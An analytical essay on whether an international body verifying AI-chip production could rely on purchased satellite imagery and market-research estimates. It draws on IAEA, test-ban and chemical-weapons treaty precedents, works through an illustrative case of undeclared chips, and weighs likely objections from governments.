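The final stage has also become easier. Planet now builds satellites for governments, launches them and hands over operational control, according to Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business*, which mentions deals with Japan, Germany and Sweden. A body could also reserve time on a satellite without owning it. *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026), from Planet Labs, describes a deal that gives Germany's civil authorities dedicated use of high-resolution satellites and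 keeps the data on computers in Europe. If the body chose the targets through its own control system, the manufacturer might never learn what the body was looking at. But an American-built satellite would still need an American export licence, and the body might depend on the manufacturer for software repairs.

The political objections to the French plan remain. The expense would also be hard to justify for an agreement on chips, because the body would still have to buy production estimates from research firms.

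## How purchased data becomes a finding against a state

The harm from a research firm's wrong estimate depends on what the verification body does with it. An honest government may need a few days of paperwork to answer a mistaken question. An unjustified inspection puts that government under suspicion and may expose trade or military secrets, and a false finding can lead to sanctions. The body therefore needs stronger evidence for each successive step. The main verification treaties broadly follow this pattern, but their rules on what counts as evidence differ a good deal.

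### What three treaties accept

The IAEA has the most freedom. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it can ask a state to clarify any of its reports. It can also request a special inspection if it considers that information from the state and from routine inspections "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The agency could well reach that conclusion because of a purchased image. According to the IAEA's record, the Board acknowledged during the negotiations that led to the additional protocol that extra information, sampling and access would help the agency detect undeclared activities.

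The protocol lets inspectors visit more places to resolve an inconsistency, but before asking for access, the agency must normally give the state a chance to explain. The agency "shall not draw any conclusions" about the inconsistency until the state has had that chance.

The IAEA does not claim certainty for its findings. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) explains in a footnote that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is not possible, so the agency must draw "reasonable" inferences, taking into account "all the available information". Some member states have questioned how the agency uses this discretion, and in 2014 it replied with a long *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*.

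The treaty banning nuclear tests is much stricter about the evidence needed for an inspection. The CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023) lets a state ask another to explain "any matter which may cause concern about possible non-compliance", and the other must answer within 48 hours. A newspaper article or a bought image would be enough for that. But Article IV requires a state to base a request for an on-site inspection on data from the International Monitoring System, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both, and does not mention purchased data.

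The list is a compromise. Some negotiators wanted to exclude national technical means as well, because they expected the few states with good satellites to use them in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on including them, according to the American analysis of the treaty in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. A government could perhaps buy a commercial image and present it as part of its own national technical means, since the article does not define the term. Purchased data could also influence the vote on an inspection without being grounds for requesting one, because once a state has made a valid request, the head of the organisation must pass on any other information the secretariat holds that he considers relevant.

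No state has tested these rules, because the treaty has not entered into force. The organisation has run exercises for on-site inspections, but the procedure for asking questions "has received far less attention", according to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024). An AI verification body would probably ask questions much more often than it carried out inspections, so it would need to practise both.

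The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets a lower bar for evidence. A state can ask another to explain "any situation which may be considered ambiguous", and the other must answer within ten days. It can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state. Its inspection request must include "all appropriate information on the basis of which a concern has arisen" and must not be unfounded. This wording does not exclude satellite images or market research reports.

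The voting rules make the difference larger. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, so 22 abstentions can block it. The chemical weapons council has 41 members, and a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of them, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. A state with mediocre evidence could easily get an inspection under the chemical weapons convention when the same evidence would not have won enough votes under the test-ban treaty.

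Yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after the chemical attack on Douma, instead of launching air strikes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states tend not to use this right when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. The rules on evidence are generous, so they probably did not stop states from making a request. Openly accusing another government has political drawbacks that better data does not remove.

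### The chemical weapons advisers

In 2015 a group of scientific advisers recommended that the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which had made very little use of open-source information, start using it routinely. According to the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), the Chemical Weapons Convention gave inspectors ways to check whether a state's declaration was correct but no way to check whether the state had left out a plant.

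The advisers thought open sources could help find such plants and explain mismatches between exporters' and importers' figures for a controlled chemical. They also suggested using satellite images to plan challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. But they did not want the organisation to judge states on this material: "Any conclusions would have to be based on the organisation's own findings." The Director-General agreed with the report, according to the OPCW.

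The same limit would make sense for market research, but it lets a state avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out. The IAEA faced this problem in Syria and still reached a conclusion.

### Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. By the end of October, Syria had cleared and levelled the site. The following April the United States told the IAEA that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and told them that the building had been connected with missiles, but it barely cooperated with them after that.

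In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its report drew on several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Supplier | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, 2001–2007 | Commercial operators | The building's dimensions were comparable to those of the Yongbyon reactor in North Korea | What was inside |
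| Images of the ruin | Two member states | A central hall, shielding and a pond for spent fuel | Whether outsiders could check them |
| Radar image of the ruin | Procured by the agency | It was consistent with the two states' images | Fine detail |
| Photographs of a reactor vessel | A member state | An estimate of 843 fuel channels | Where and when someone took them |
| Soil and dust samples | The agency's inspectors | Processed uranium, graphite and stainless steel | The uranium's origin and the graphite's purity |
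| Purchase and shipping records | Various | Syria's account of one purchase did not match the paperwork | What the goods were for |

The agency used the commercial images to measure the building without depending on any government. It used the radar image to check the pictures from the two member states, which had shown the most important features. The check was fairly weak, because a coarse image can be consistent with many things, but it would have exposed a crude forgery.

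Images also helped test Syria's claim that the pumps at the site supplied river water to a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres away. From satellite images and the inspectors' visit, the agency established that the pumps had no connection to that plant before the bombing. Pipes carried river water to the building, and another pipe returned it downstream. The pumps had enough capacity to cool a reactor of the alleged size, while a missile building would not have needed them. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the treatment plant.

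The procurement records contributed less. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that builders can add to concrete to block radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA concluded only that it "cannot exclude the possibility" that the barite was for nuclear buildings. The records cast doubt on Syria's explanation but could not establish how it had used the barite.

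The samples connected the site to nuclear activity, which no picture could do. Syria said the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles. The agency judged this improbable because of the shape and distribution of the particles. But it could not determine where the particles had come from, and the types of steel it found also had non-nuclear uses.

Without the pictures from the two member states, the agency would have had a building of the right size with a suitable water supply and some unexplained uranium. That would have justified insistent questions and an inspection, but probably not the finding that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The commercial evidence alone would have justified even less. The agency said it did not have enough information to assess three other places that might have been connected with the reactor. In September 2025 it reported that samples taken from one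 of them in 2024 also contained processed uranium.

The same 2011 report describes a case that Syria did close. Inspectors had found unexpected uranium particles at a small declared research reactor, and Syria's first explanation did not fit the samples. Syria then said that the particles came from unreported experiments with uranium from a plant at Homs. In April 2011 it let inspectors take samples there, and the results were "not inconsistent" with the new account. The new explanation and the visit were enough for the agency to move the matter to routine safeguards, even though Syria had changed its story.

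Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, called its conclusion on Dair Alzour "the best assessment of the Agency" and said Syria had been given ample time to cooperate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In June the Board found Syria in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which took no action. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, while six, including Russia and China, voted against it and 11 abstained.

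### How courts treat images and second-hand reports

A council of governments does not have to follow a court's rules of evidence. But an accused state will look for weaknesses in the evidence that a court would recognise, and some cases could go to court. Under the test-ban treaty, for example, the parties to a dispute can agree to take it to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states.

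The ICJ accepts indirect evidence where one state controls the place in question. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid them. In its 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case, the court said that a state in Britain's position could rely more freely on inference if the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". It found that Albania must have known about the mines, because Albania had kept a close watch on that coast. But it did not accept that Yugoslavia had laid them. The court treated a witness's account of what others had told him as an unconfirmed allegation.

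In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice warned in 1986 that many press reports of the same fact may come from a single source, and that such reports, however many there are, carry no more weight as evidence than that source. The same applies to reports from market research firms that share a source.

In 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the court also said it would be cautious about material that a party had prepared specially for the case. By that reasoning, a study that a verification body commissions after becoming suspicious would be harder to defend than a figure that a firm had already sold to hundreds of investors.

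Satellite images have not always settled the matter by themselves either. Costa Rica accused Nicaragua of cutting a new channel through disputed wetland in 2010. Nicaragua replied that it had only cleared an old channel, which trees had hidden. In 2015 the ICJ decided that no image from before 2010 had been shown to contain a channel on that course. It also considered physical evidence, including large old trees that had stood in the channel's bed.

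The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia dealt with a problem much like the one a restrictive data licence creates. The United States gave it aerial images of places around Srebrenica where Bosnian Serb forces had buried their victims, on condition that nobody disclosed how it had produced them. In the trial of General Zdravko Tolimir, the defence objected that it could not test the method. The judges accepted the images in 2012. They could compare them with other evidence, because investigators had dug at such places and found bodies. A research firm's estimate of chip output would be harder to accept if its method were secret, because investigators often cannot check the estimate on site.

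### Evidence that an accused state can test

A verification body should be able to say where each piece of purchased data came from. For an image, it should record the satellite, the time, the angle and every change analysts made to it. These details can determine what the image proves. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council two satellite images of an Iraqi munitions depot as evidence that Iraq had cleaned it up before an inspection. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, pointed out that the images were taken several weeks apart and said the change between them could just as easily have been routine.

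For market research, the body should record when it received each version of the workbook, along with the vendor's answers about its sources.

The body must also be able to show that nobody has altered the file. The vendor can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and sign it electronically at delivery. Anyone with the file can later recompute the code and compare the two. This protects the accused state against tampering by the body, but not against false information already in the file when it arrived. The body therefore still needs a second source to guard against planted material, which *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* describes as a risk even in scientific literature.

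Other people should be able to repeat the analysis. The CTBTO's treaty largely makes this possible by requiring the secretariat to give every member state the raw and processed data and, on request, the techniques it used to analyse them. A government with its own seismologists can then check whether a tremor was an earthquake. A chip verification body could share Epoch AI's free estimates in this way, but not most paid ones. When it can't share the data, it could give the same data to two teams of analysts without telling one of them which state was under suspicion.

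The accused state's right to reply is the hardest requirement to reconcile with a commercial contract. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspected state gets 48 hours to comment on the draft inspection report, and the organisation must attach the state's comments to the final version. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state take part in the review. These rights mean little if a licence forbids the verification body to show the state the evidence. In that case, the body should leave the data out of the finding and check whether the remaining evidence is strong enough.

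### From 1.20 million chips to a finding

In the earlier example, a state declared 1.00 million chips while five vendors' estimates averaged 1.20 million. An honest state would face such a gap about one time in 19 if the vendors' errors were correlated. We now assume that the AI agreement has copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures. The remaining numbers in this example are invented.

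The body first checks whether the state and the vendors counted the same thing. The agreement counts chips that pass their final test during the year. The vendors counted every chip that left a packaging plant, including 40,000 that failed the test, which the state had reported separately. Removing these lowers the vendors' average to 1.16 million and the gap to 160,000. An honest state would face a gap of that size about one time in ten.

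The process could end here if the vendors included a cheaper model that falls below the agreement's threshold, since that could explain the whole gap. The body would also have to stop if the agreement did not define production. The OPCW's advisers found that some governments had not declared certain types of chemical plant because they interpreted the requirement differently. The problem could be worse for chips because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 largely still hold.

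The gap remains, so the body looks for evidence from outside the vendors' reports. Each chip uses eight memory stacks, so the 1.04 million chips the state says it packaged needed 8.32 million stacks. Customs records from the exporting countries show that 9.28 million entered the country. The extra 960,000 would be enough for another 120,000 chips. Before treating this as independent support, the body has to ask the vendors whether they used the same customs records. If the records had shown only about 8.3 million stacks, the body should have dropped the matter, unless the state also makes its own memory.

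The body then asks the state to account for the 960,000 stacks. Its letter can cite the customs figures and omit the vendors' estimates, which avoids any problem with the vendors' licences. The convention's ten-day limit suits this question better than the test-ban treaty's 48 hours, because a year's accounts don't disappear as quickly as the physical traces of an explosion.

The state replies that 400,000 stacks went into a telecoms product outside the agreement, that packaging machines ruined 160,000, and that the remaining 400,000 are in a warehouse. It sends contracts and scrap records for the first two groups, and the body confirms them with the buyer and the recycling company. It sends only a letter for the warehouse stock. Convincing records for that stock would have ended the case. Without them, enough memory for 50,000 chips is still unexplained, a quarter of the original gap.

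An inspection is now much more practical because the body has an address, which it could not have got from the vendors' national total. But another member state still has to request the inspection, and it may not want to accuse a powerful government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by letting anomalies in the data trigger inspections automatically. A trigger based on the vendors' average would send inspectors to too many honest states, but one based on memory shipments would be easier to defend if the customs records were reliable.

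Inspectors count 80,000 stacks in the warehouse instead of 400,000. The missing 320,000 would be enough for 40,000 chips. At the packaging plant, the testing machines' logs show that 1.04 million chips passed, 40,000 more than the state declared. If inspectors had found all the stacks and the logs had matched the declaration, the body would have closed the case and told the vendors that their estimates were too high.

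The body can now draft a finding that the state made 1.04 million chips and declared 1.00 million. It should base the finding on the logs and the stack count. The vendors were right that the declaration was too low, but a finding based on their original average would have accused the state of hiding 200,000 chips, five times the true number. The state can then respond to the draft. It might show that the machines tested 40,000 chips twice, but it would still have to explain the missing memory.

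If the state has no such answer, the member states must decide whether the false figure was a bookkeeping error or a deliberate breach, because the inspectors' count does not show which it was. A state that corrects its declaration and lets inspectors examine its records might be treated as Syria was over its research reactor, with the matter returning to routine checks.

If a state refused to admit the inspectors, the body would have a surplus of memory and a set of estimates, but nothing comparable to the uranium particles from Dair Alzour. It would not be justified in saying that hidden chips were "very likely". It could report that it was unable to verify the declaration and that the state had broken its duty to give access. The IAEA's Board did much the same in April 1993. It found North Korea in non-compliance after the country refused to open the two suspected waste sites, without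 needing to establish how much plutonium the country had made.

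## States' objections to evidence from outside official channels

A government that expects an unfavourable finding can dispute the evidence or argue that the verification body had no right to use it. Governments have made the second argument for decades, on grounds ranging from the body's lack of authority to the need to protect trade secrets. Buying data answers some of these objections but strengthens others.

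### Russia and the state-level concept

The IAEA used to decide how often to inspect mainly by the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material in it, so two countries with identical reactors could expect identical treatment. Under its state-level concept, the agency plans its work for each country as a whole, using everything it knows about that country, including outside information. By 2013 it had such plans for 53 states and wanted to extend them to the rest.

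Russia attacked the idea at a closed Board meeting in June 2012, so fiercely that some people present said they were shocked. Most people interviewed for *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs 2012) thought the real quarrel was with the United States. Russia feared, among other things, that the agency might use intelligence to draw conclusions that would later justify American military action. But it also had complaints about safeguards themselves. It wanted the Board to approve the concept, while the secretariat (the agency's staff) believed it already had the authority. Russia also complained of double standards, because South Korea had enriched uranium with lasers without reporting it and had not been found non-compliant.

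The General Conference, the annual meeting of all the agency's members, asked for an explanation. In reply, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) promised conclusions that were "independent, objective and based upon the Secretariat's own findings". It listed six factors the agency would consider, such as a state's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors, and ruled out political ones. But its account of how the agency collects information covered open sources and third parties in a single phrase.

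A month later, delegates argued over the wording of a draft resolution. It said that the secretariat considered the credibility and reliability of "the information", where the previous year's text had referred to the reliability of the source. According to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Second Meeting* (2013), Russia preferred the old wording and Iran wanted to mention both. Iran's version was the best of the three, because a verification body has to check both. A respected research firm can publish a bad estimate of one factory, and a hostile government can pass on a genuine photograph. Switzerland and Argentina, which were not among the agency's usual critics, also had reservations about extending the concept to every state.

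The secretariat gave a much longer answer in August 2014. The IAEA explained that each year it received around 700,000 entries in states' accounting reports but only about 150 reports of refused nuclear purchases. It had contracts with about 20 independent suppliers of satellite images and subscribed to commercial databases such as Factiva, which collects news. Its staff checked the source, accuracy and relevance of each item. The secretariat admitted that some third-party information had turned out not to be credible.

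The admission is reassuring because it shows that the checks sometimes reject evidence. The numbers are less reassuring, since one forged document could do more harm than thousands of accounting entries could undo. The secretariat also did all the checking itself, so a suspicious government had to trust the secretariat's own assurance that the checks were any good.

In September 2014 Russia proposed that if the secretariat suspected undeclared activities in a state that had no additional protocol and was not cooperating, it should have to describe its information to the Board and defend it in open discussion. The United States objected that this went beyond what the Board had discussed, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015). Argentina thought Russia's proposals might help with its own concerns. Talks on the resolution continued until midnight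 the next day, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2015).

The members then adopted a resolution by consensus that gave each state more say over what inspectors did on its territory, by requiring its agreement to the practical arrangements. But the resolution evidently did not include the duty to defend information that Russia wanted, because Russia was still asking for it a month later. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, demanded that the secretariat disclose the origin of any information it had not obtained through its own inspections. He warned that intelligence services might use the agency to check their own reports and so turn its safeguards department into "their branch".

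The following year's resolution welcomed the IAEA's assurance that it would use such information only to apply a state's own safeguards agreement, but did not require the agency to reveal its sources. The agency kept the concept and later made its methods more uniform, helped by experts from several countries, including Russia. By mid-2025 it had drawn up or updated plans for 45 states in this way.

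A body that bought its data could meet Russia's demand more easily than one that relied on intelligence, because it could name a satellite company without endangering a spy, provided the licence allowed it. But buying data does not give the body authority to use it. The members would have to write that authority into the agreement, along with rules for choosing vendors, or they would repeat the quarrel of 2012. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* proposes a code of ethics for verification organisations, which might improve the analysts' work but would not give Russia the right it wanted to question the evidence.

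### Iran's complaints about forged documents

In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a building in Tehran. That September Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near the city, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. Iran has never given an explanation that the agency accepts.

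On 31 May 2025 the IAEA issued an assessment of Turquzabad and three other places, and wrote that it had evaluated all the safeguards-relevant information available to it. Within days, Iran (2025) replied that the agency should use only "verified, credible, and non-controversial sources". Iran claimed that the main conclusions came entirely from Israel, which was sabotaging its nuclear programme and killing its scientists.

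Iran's objections to particular pieces of evidence varied in strength. The agency had concluded that a small undeclared plant operated at Varamin until 2003. Iran said that the documents behind this conclusion were fabricated and that the site had extracted sodium sulphate. It also disputed the agency's view that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad, because the agency cited a "single poor-quality satellite image" as evidence. Iran was disputing how much the agency could infer from that image, not its authenticity, and a second image from another supplier might have helped to settle the point.

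The uranium particles were harder for Iran to dismiss, because forged documents could not explain uranium in a warehouse. Iran attributed the particles to sabotage and promised further evidence. It also complained that the agency had never asked it about some of the claims, including one about cylinders for uranium hexafluoride at Varamin. If that is true, the agency made a mistake that better sources would not have corrected.

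The demand for non-controversial sources is unworkable. An accused state can make any source controversial by disputing it, so meeting the demand would give that state a veto over the evidence.

The Board was not persuaded, and on 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance. In its resolution, published by the IAEA, the Board gave as one reason Iran's failure to provide technically credible explanations for the particles, which the inspectors had collected themselves.

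Israel attacked the next day, and Iran's argument changed. In November 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025) blamed the state of inspections on the Israeli and American attacks. The Board nevertheless voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to call for full access. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Iran International.

By June 2026 Iran was hardly arguing about evidence. Its *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026) counts at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities and does not mention forged documents. Iran argued that nobody can expect normal inspections of places under threat of bombing, and that certain powers were using the IAEA as a tool of foreign policy. The IAEA's Board adopted the resolution anyway on 10 June. The resolution's opening paragraph, in the IAEA's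 *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), commends the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts".

Buying data therefore answers the charge of forgery fairly well for satellite images, but less well for market research, which is harder to check. It does not reassure a government that fears attack. A state might even worry that a well-researched list of its chip factories would help saboteurs, although a rival capable of sabotage could probably compile its own.

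### The spying scandal in Iraq

Russia's fear that intelligence services would take over an inspectorate had a precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane.

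Because Iraq was hiding weapons documents, UNSCOM began to listen to Iraqi radio traffic, with help from several governments. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own spying. According to the Washington Post, American agents had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge. The State Department replied that it had supported the inspectors' work and had not used them to undermine Iraq's government. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back.

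In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees paid out of Iraq's oil revenue. Hans Blix, its head, insisted that governments could give the commission intelligence but would get none in return. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images, so it could study a site without asking the United States for pictures.

These rules did not stop the accusations. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein said the inspectors were doing intelligence work. But the rules helped UNMOVIC reach its own conclusions. Blix later said that his inspectors had found something at only three of the places intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. After the American-led invasion that March, the occupying powers searched the country and found no stockpiles either.

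Capture by a powerful state is the objection that buying data answers best, because the verification body chooses its own questions and owes the seller only money. But UNMOVIC's independence also depended on who paid its staff and on what it refused to hand over. A chip inspectorate that bought all its data but borrowed its analysts from one government would face the same suspicion as UNSCOM did. That government may also have power over the vendors, as the image restrictions of 2026 showed.

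### The panel that Russia closed

From 2009, a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea, relying heavily on commercial data. By the end it had eight members, including one from Russia and one from China. The sanctions limit North Korea's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. To check compliance, the panel tracked tankers by their broadcast signals and used satellite images to show ships transferring oil at sea or unloading it at North Korean ports.

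The images could show that a tanker had arrived, but not how much oil it carried. American submissions to the UN therefore gave several totals, depending on whether the tankers were a third full, half full or 90% full. In 2018, the United States asked the UN to declare that North Korea had passed the limit. Russia and China blocked the request, and Russia asked for more information. Both countries had a diplomatic interest in blocking it, but the uncertainty was real. States could raise the same objection to an estimate of a packaging plant's output that is based on an assumption about how busy the plant was.

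The Security Council had to renew the mandate of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea every year. In March 2024 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia's ambassador complained that the panel reprinted biased information and analysed newspaper headlines and poor-quality pictures. Russia also wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions. The panel was then investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine, which is a more convincing explanation for the veto than Russia's complaints about the panel's evidence.

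Better data would not have saved the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and might have led to its end sooner. OPEC's ministers had similarly dropped a source whose figures they disliked, but they replaced it. The sanctions on North Korea stayed in force, but the UN lost its means of monitoring them.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. North Korea's foreign minister called the team unlawful. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. No veto can close the team, but it has no Russian or Chinese members to question drafts before publication. The old panel's reports were harder to dismiss because Russian and Chinese experts had helped write them.

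An AI agreement could protect its verification body with a permanent mandate that only a large majority of members could end. It could do less to prevent partisan use of the data, because governments unhappy with the body's caution could buy the same estimates from the same vendors and publish their own accusations.

### Open and closed economies

Taiwan's listed companies publish their revenue every month. South Korea's customs service publishes export figures, including those for semiconductors, before the month is over. Outsiders can learn much less about an unlisted Chinese company such as Huawei. SMIC, which is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, reports how many wafers it ships but not how many of them are for AI processors. In 2023 the Chinese data provider Wind stopped some foreign customers from seeing certain business records.

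Suppose an open country and a closed one each make a million chips, and vendors' estimates have a standard error of 5% for the open country and 25% for the closed one. If the verification body asks questions only when the gap exceeds two standard errors, the open country has to explain a gap of just over 100,000 chips. The closed country could hide almost 500,000 before the body would be expected to question it.

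This is the objection that buying data most clearly makes worse. Buying data also gives governments a reason to publish less, since a country that closes its customs records faces fewer awkward questions.

The IAEA now sets standard goals for how likely it should be to detect each route to a weapon, then chooses the mix of inspections and analysis that will meet them in each country. It argues that this lets it treat states differently without discriminating. A chip inspectorate could similarly set the smallest amount of hidden production it wanted to detect in every country, and send more inspectors where the purchased data was poor.

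The closed country would then complain about the inspectors. Iran objected in its June 2026 paper that it had 3% of the world's nuclear facilities but was the subject of a fifth of the agency's verification work. The comparison is misleading, because an enrichment plant needs far more checking than an ordinary power reactor. Still, a verification body could weaken such a complaint by promising in advance to reduce inspections if a country opened its records.

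### Trade secrets

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for details of their stocks, their unfilled orders and the main buyers of each product. Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that the government had other tools if companies did not respond. South Korea's government passed on its companies' worries about trade secrets. TSMC answered but left out information about individual customers, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly withheld sensitive details too.

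Companies that would not reveal their customers still gave the department enough data to report, in January 2022, that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. A verification body checking national totals would mostly need combined figures like this one.

A company has less reason to object when the verification body buys an estimate that the company's competitors can buy too. But combining figures that are harmless on their own can reveal a trade secret. If analysts know how many dies entered a packaging plant, and inspectors know how many chips came out, together they can calculate the share of dies that the plant ruins. Chipmakers guard that number because a rival could use it to work out how much each working chip costs to make. Buying data therefore reduces the trade-secret problem at first, but may increase it once the body can combine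 the estimates with inspectors' data.

The body would need strict rules for its own staff. The IAEA keeps safeguards information on a separate network, gives employees access only to what their work requires and logs what they do. Their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. Companies might reasonably want more, such as a ban on analysts working for chipmakers or investment funds for a year or two after leaving.

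### What five governments would probably say

None of the governments most concerned appears to have published a position on letting a verification body buy data about chips. The predictions that follow are inferences from what these governments have done in other disputes.

The United States has wanted to protect sources and to obtain data from others. It opposed Russia's proposal in 2014, and in 2021 it pressed foreign companies for information about their customers. It would probably accept purchased estimates of Chinese production but resist close study of American production. Its strongest argument would be that Chinese officials who were members of the verification body could read the evidence. President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" suggests that his administration might reject the body before discussing its data.

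China could make the strongest case that commercial data is open to partisan use, because most vendors are American or from countries friendly to the United States. It might demand that the body rely on declarations and official statistics, much as Russia wanted in 2014. The body could offer to include a Chinese research firm and let Chinese experts examine the methods. That would fairly address the concern about bias, but Beijing might still refuse if it preferred not to be measured.

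Taiwan would be the most exposed to outside evidence, because its companies make most of the world's advanced processors and publish a great deal. It would also have the least say, because many states would oppose its membership. It would have good reason to object if others discussed TSMC's output at meetings it could not attend. The agreement would need to give Taiwan a right of reply that did not depend on recognising it as a state. China would probably object to that right too, especially if the evidence concerned Chinese production and came from Taiwanese companies.

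South Korea would probably accept requests for national totals and resist requests about individual plants. It helps monitor sanctions on North Korea, so it does not oppose outside evidence in principle. But its law treats some memory-chip technology as a national asset, and companies must notify the government or get its permission before transferring that technology abroad. A verification body asking how many memory stacks one factory had made would need to show the government that the question did not concern how the factory made them.

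The Netherlands matters because of ASML's machines. ASML publishes how many machines of each type it sells and what share of its sales goes to each region. But Reuters reported in January 2025 that the Dutch government was leaving most of ASML's sales to China out of its regular figures on dual-use exports. The government would probably rather give a verification body the list of machines in confidence than have the body buy and publish an estimate. The body should accept such an offer and use purchased data to check the list.
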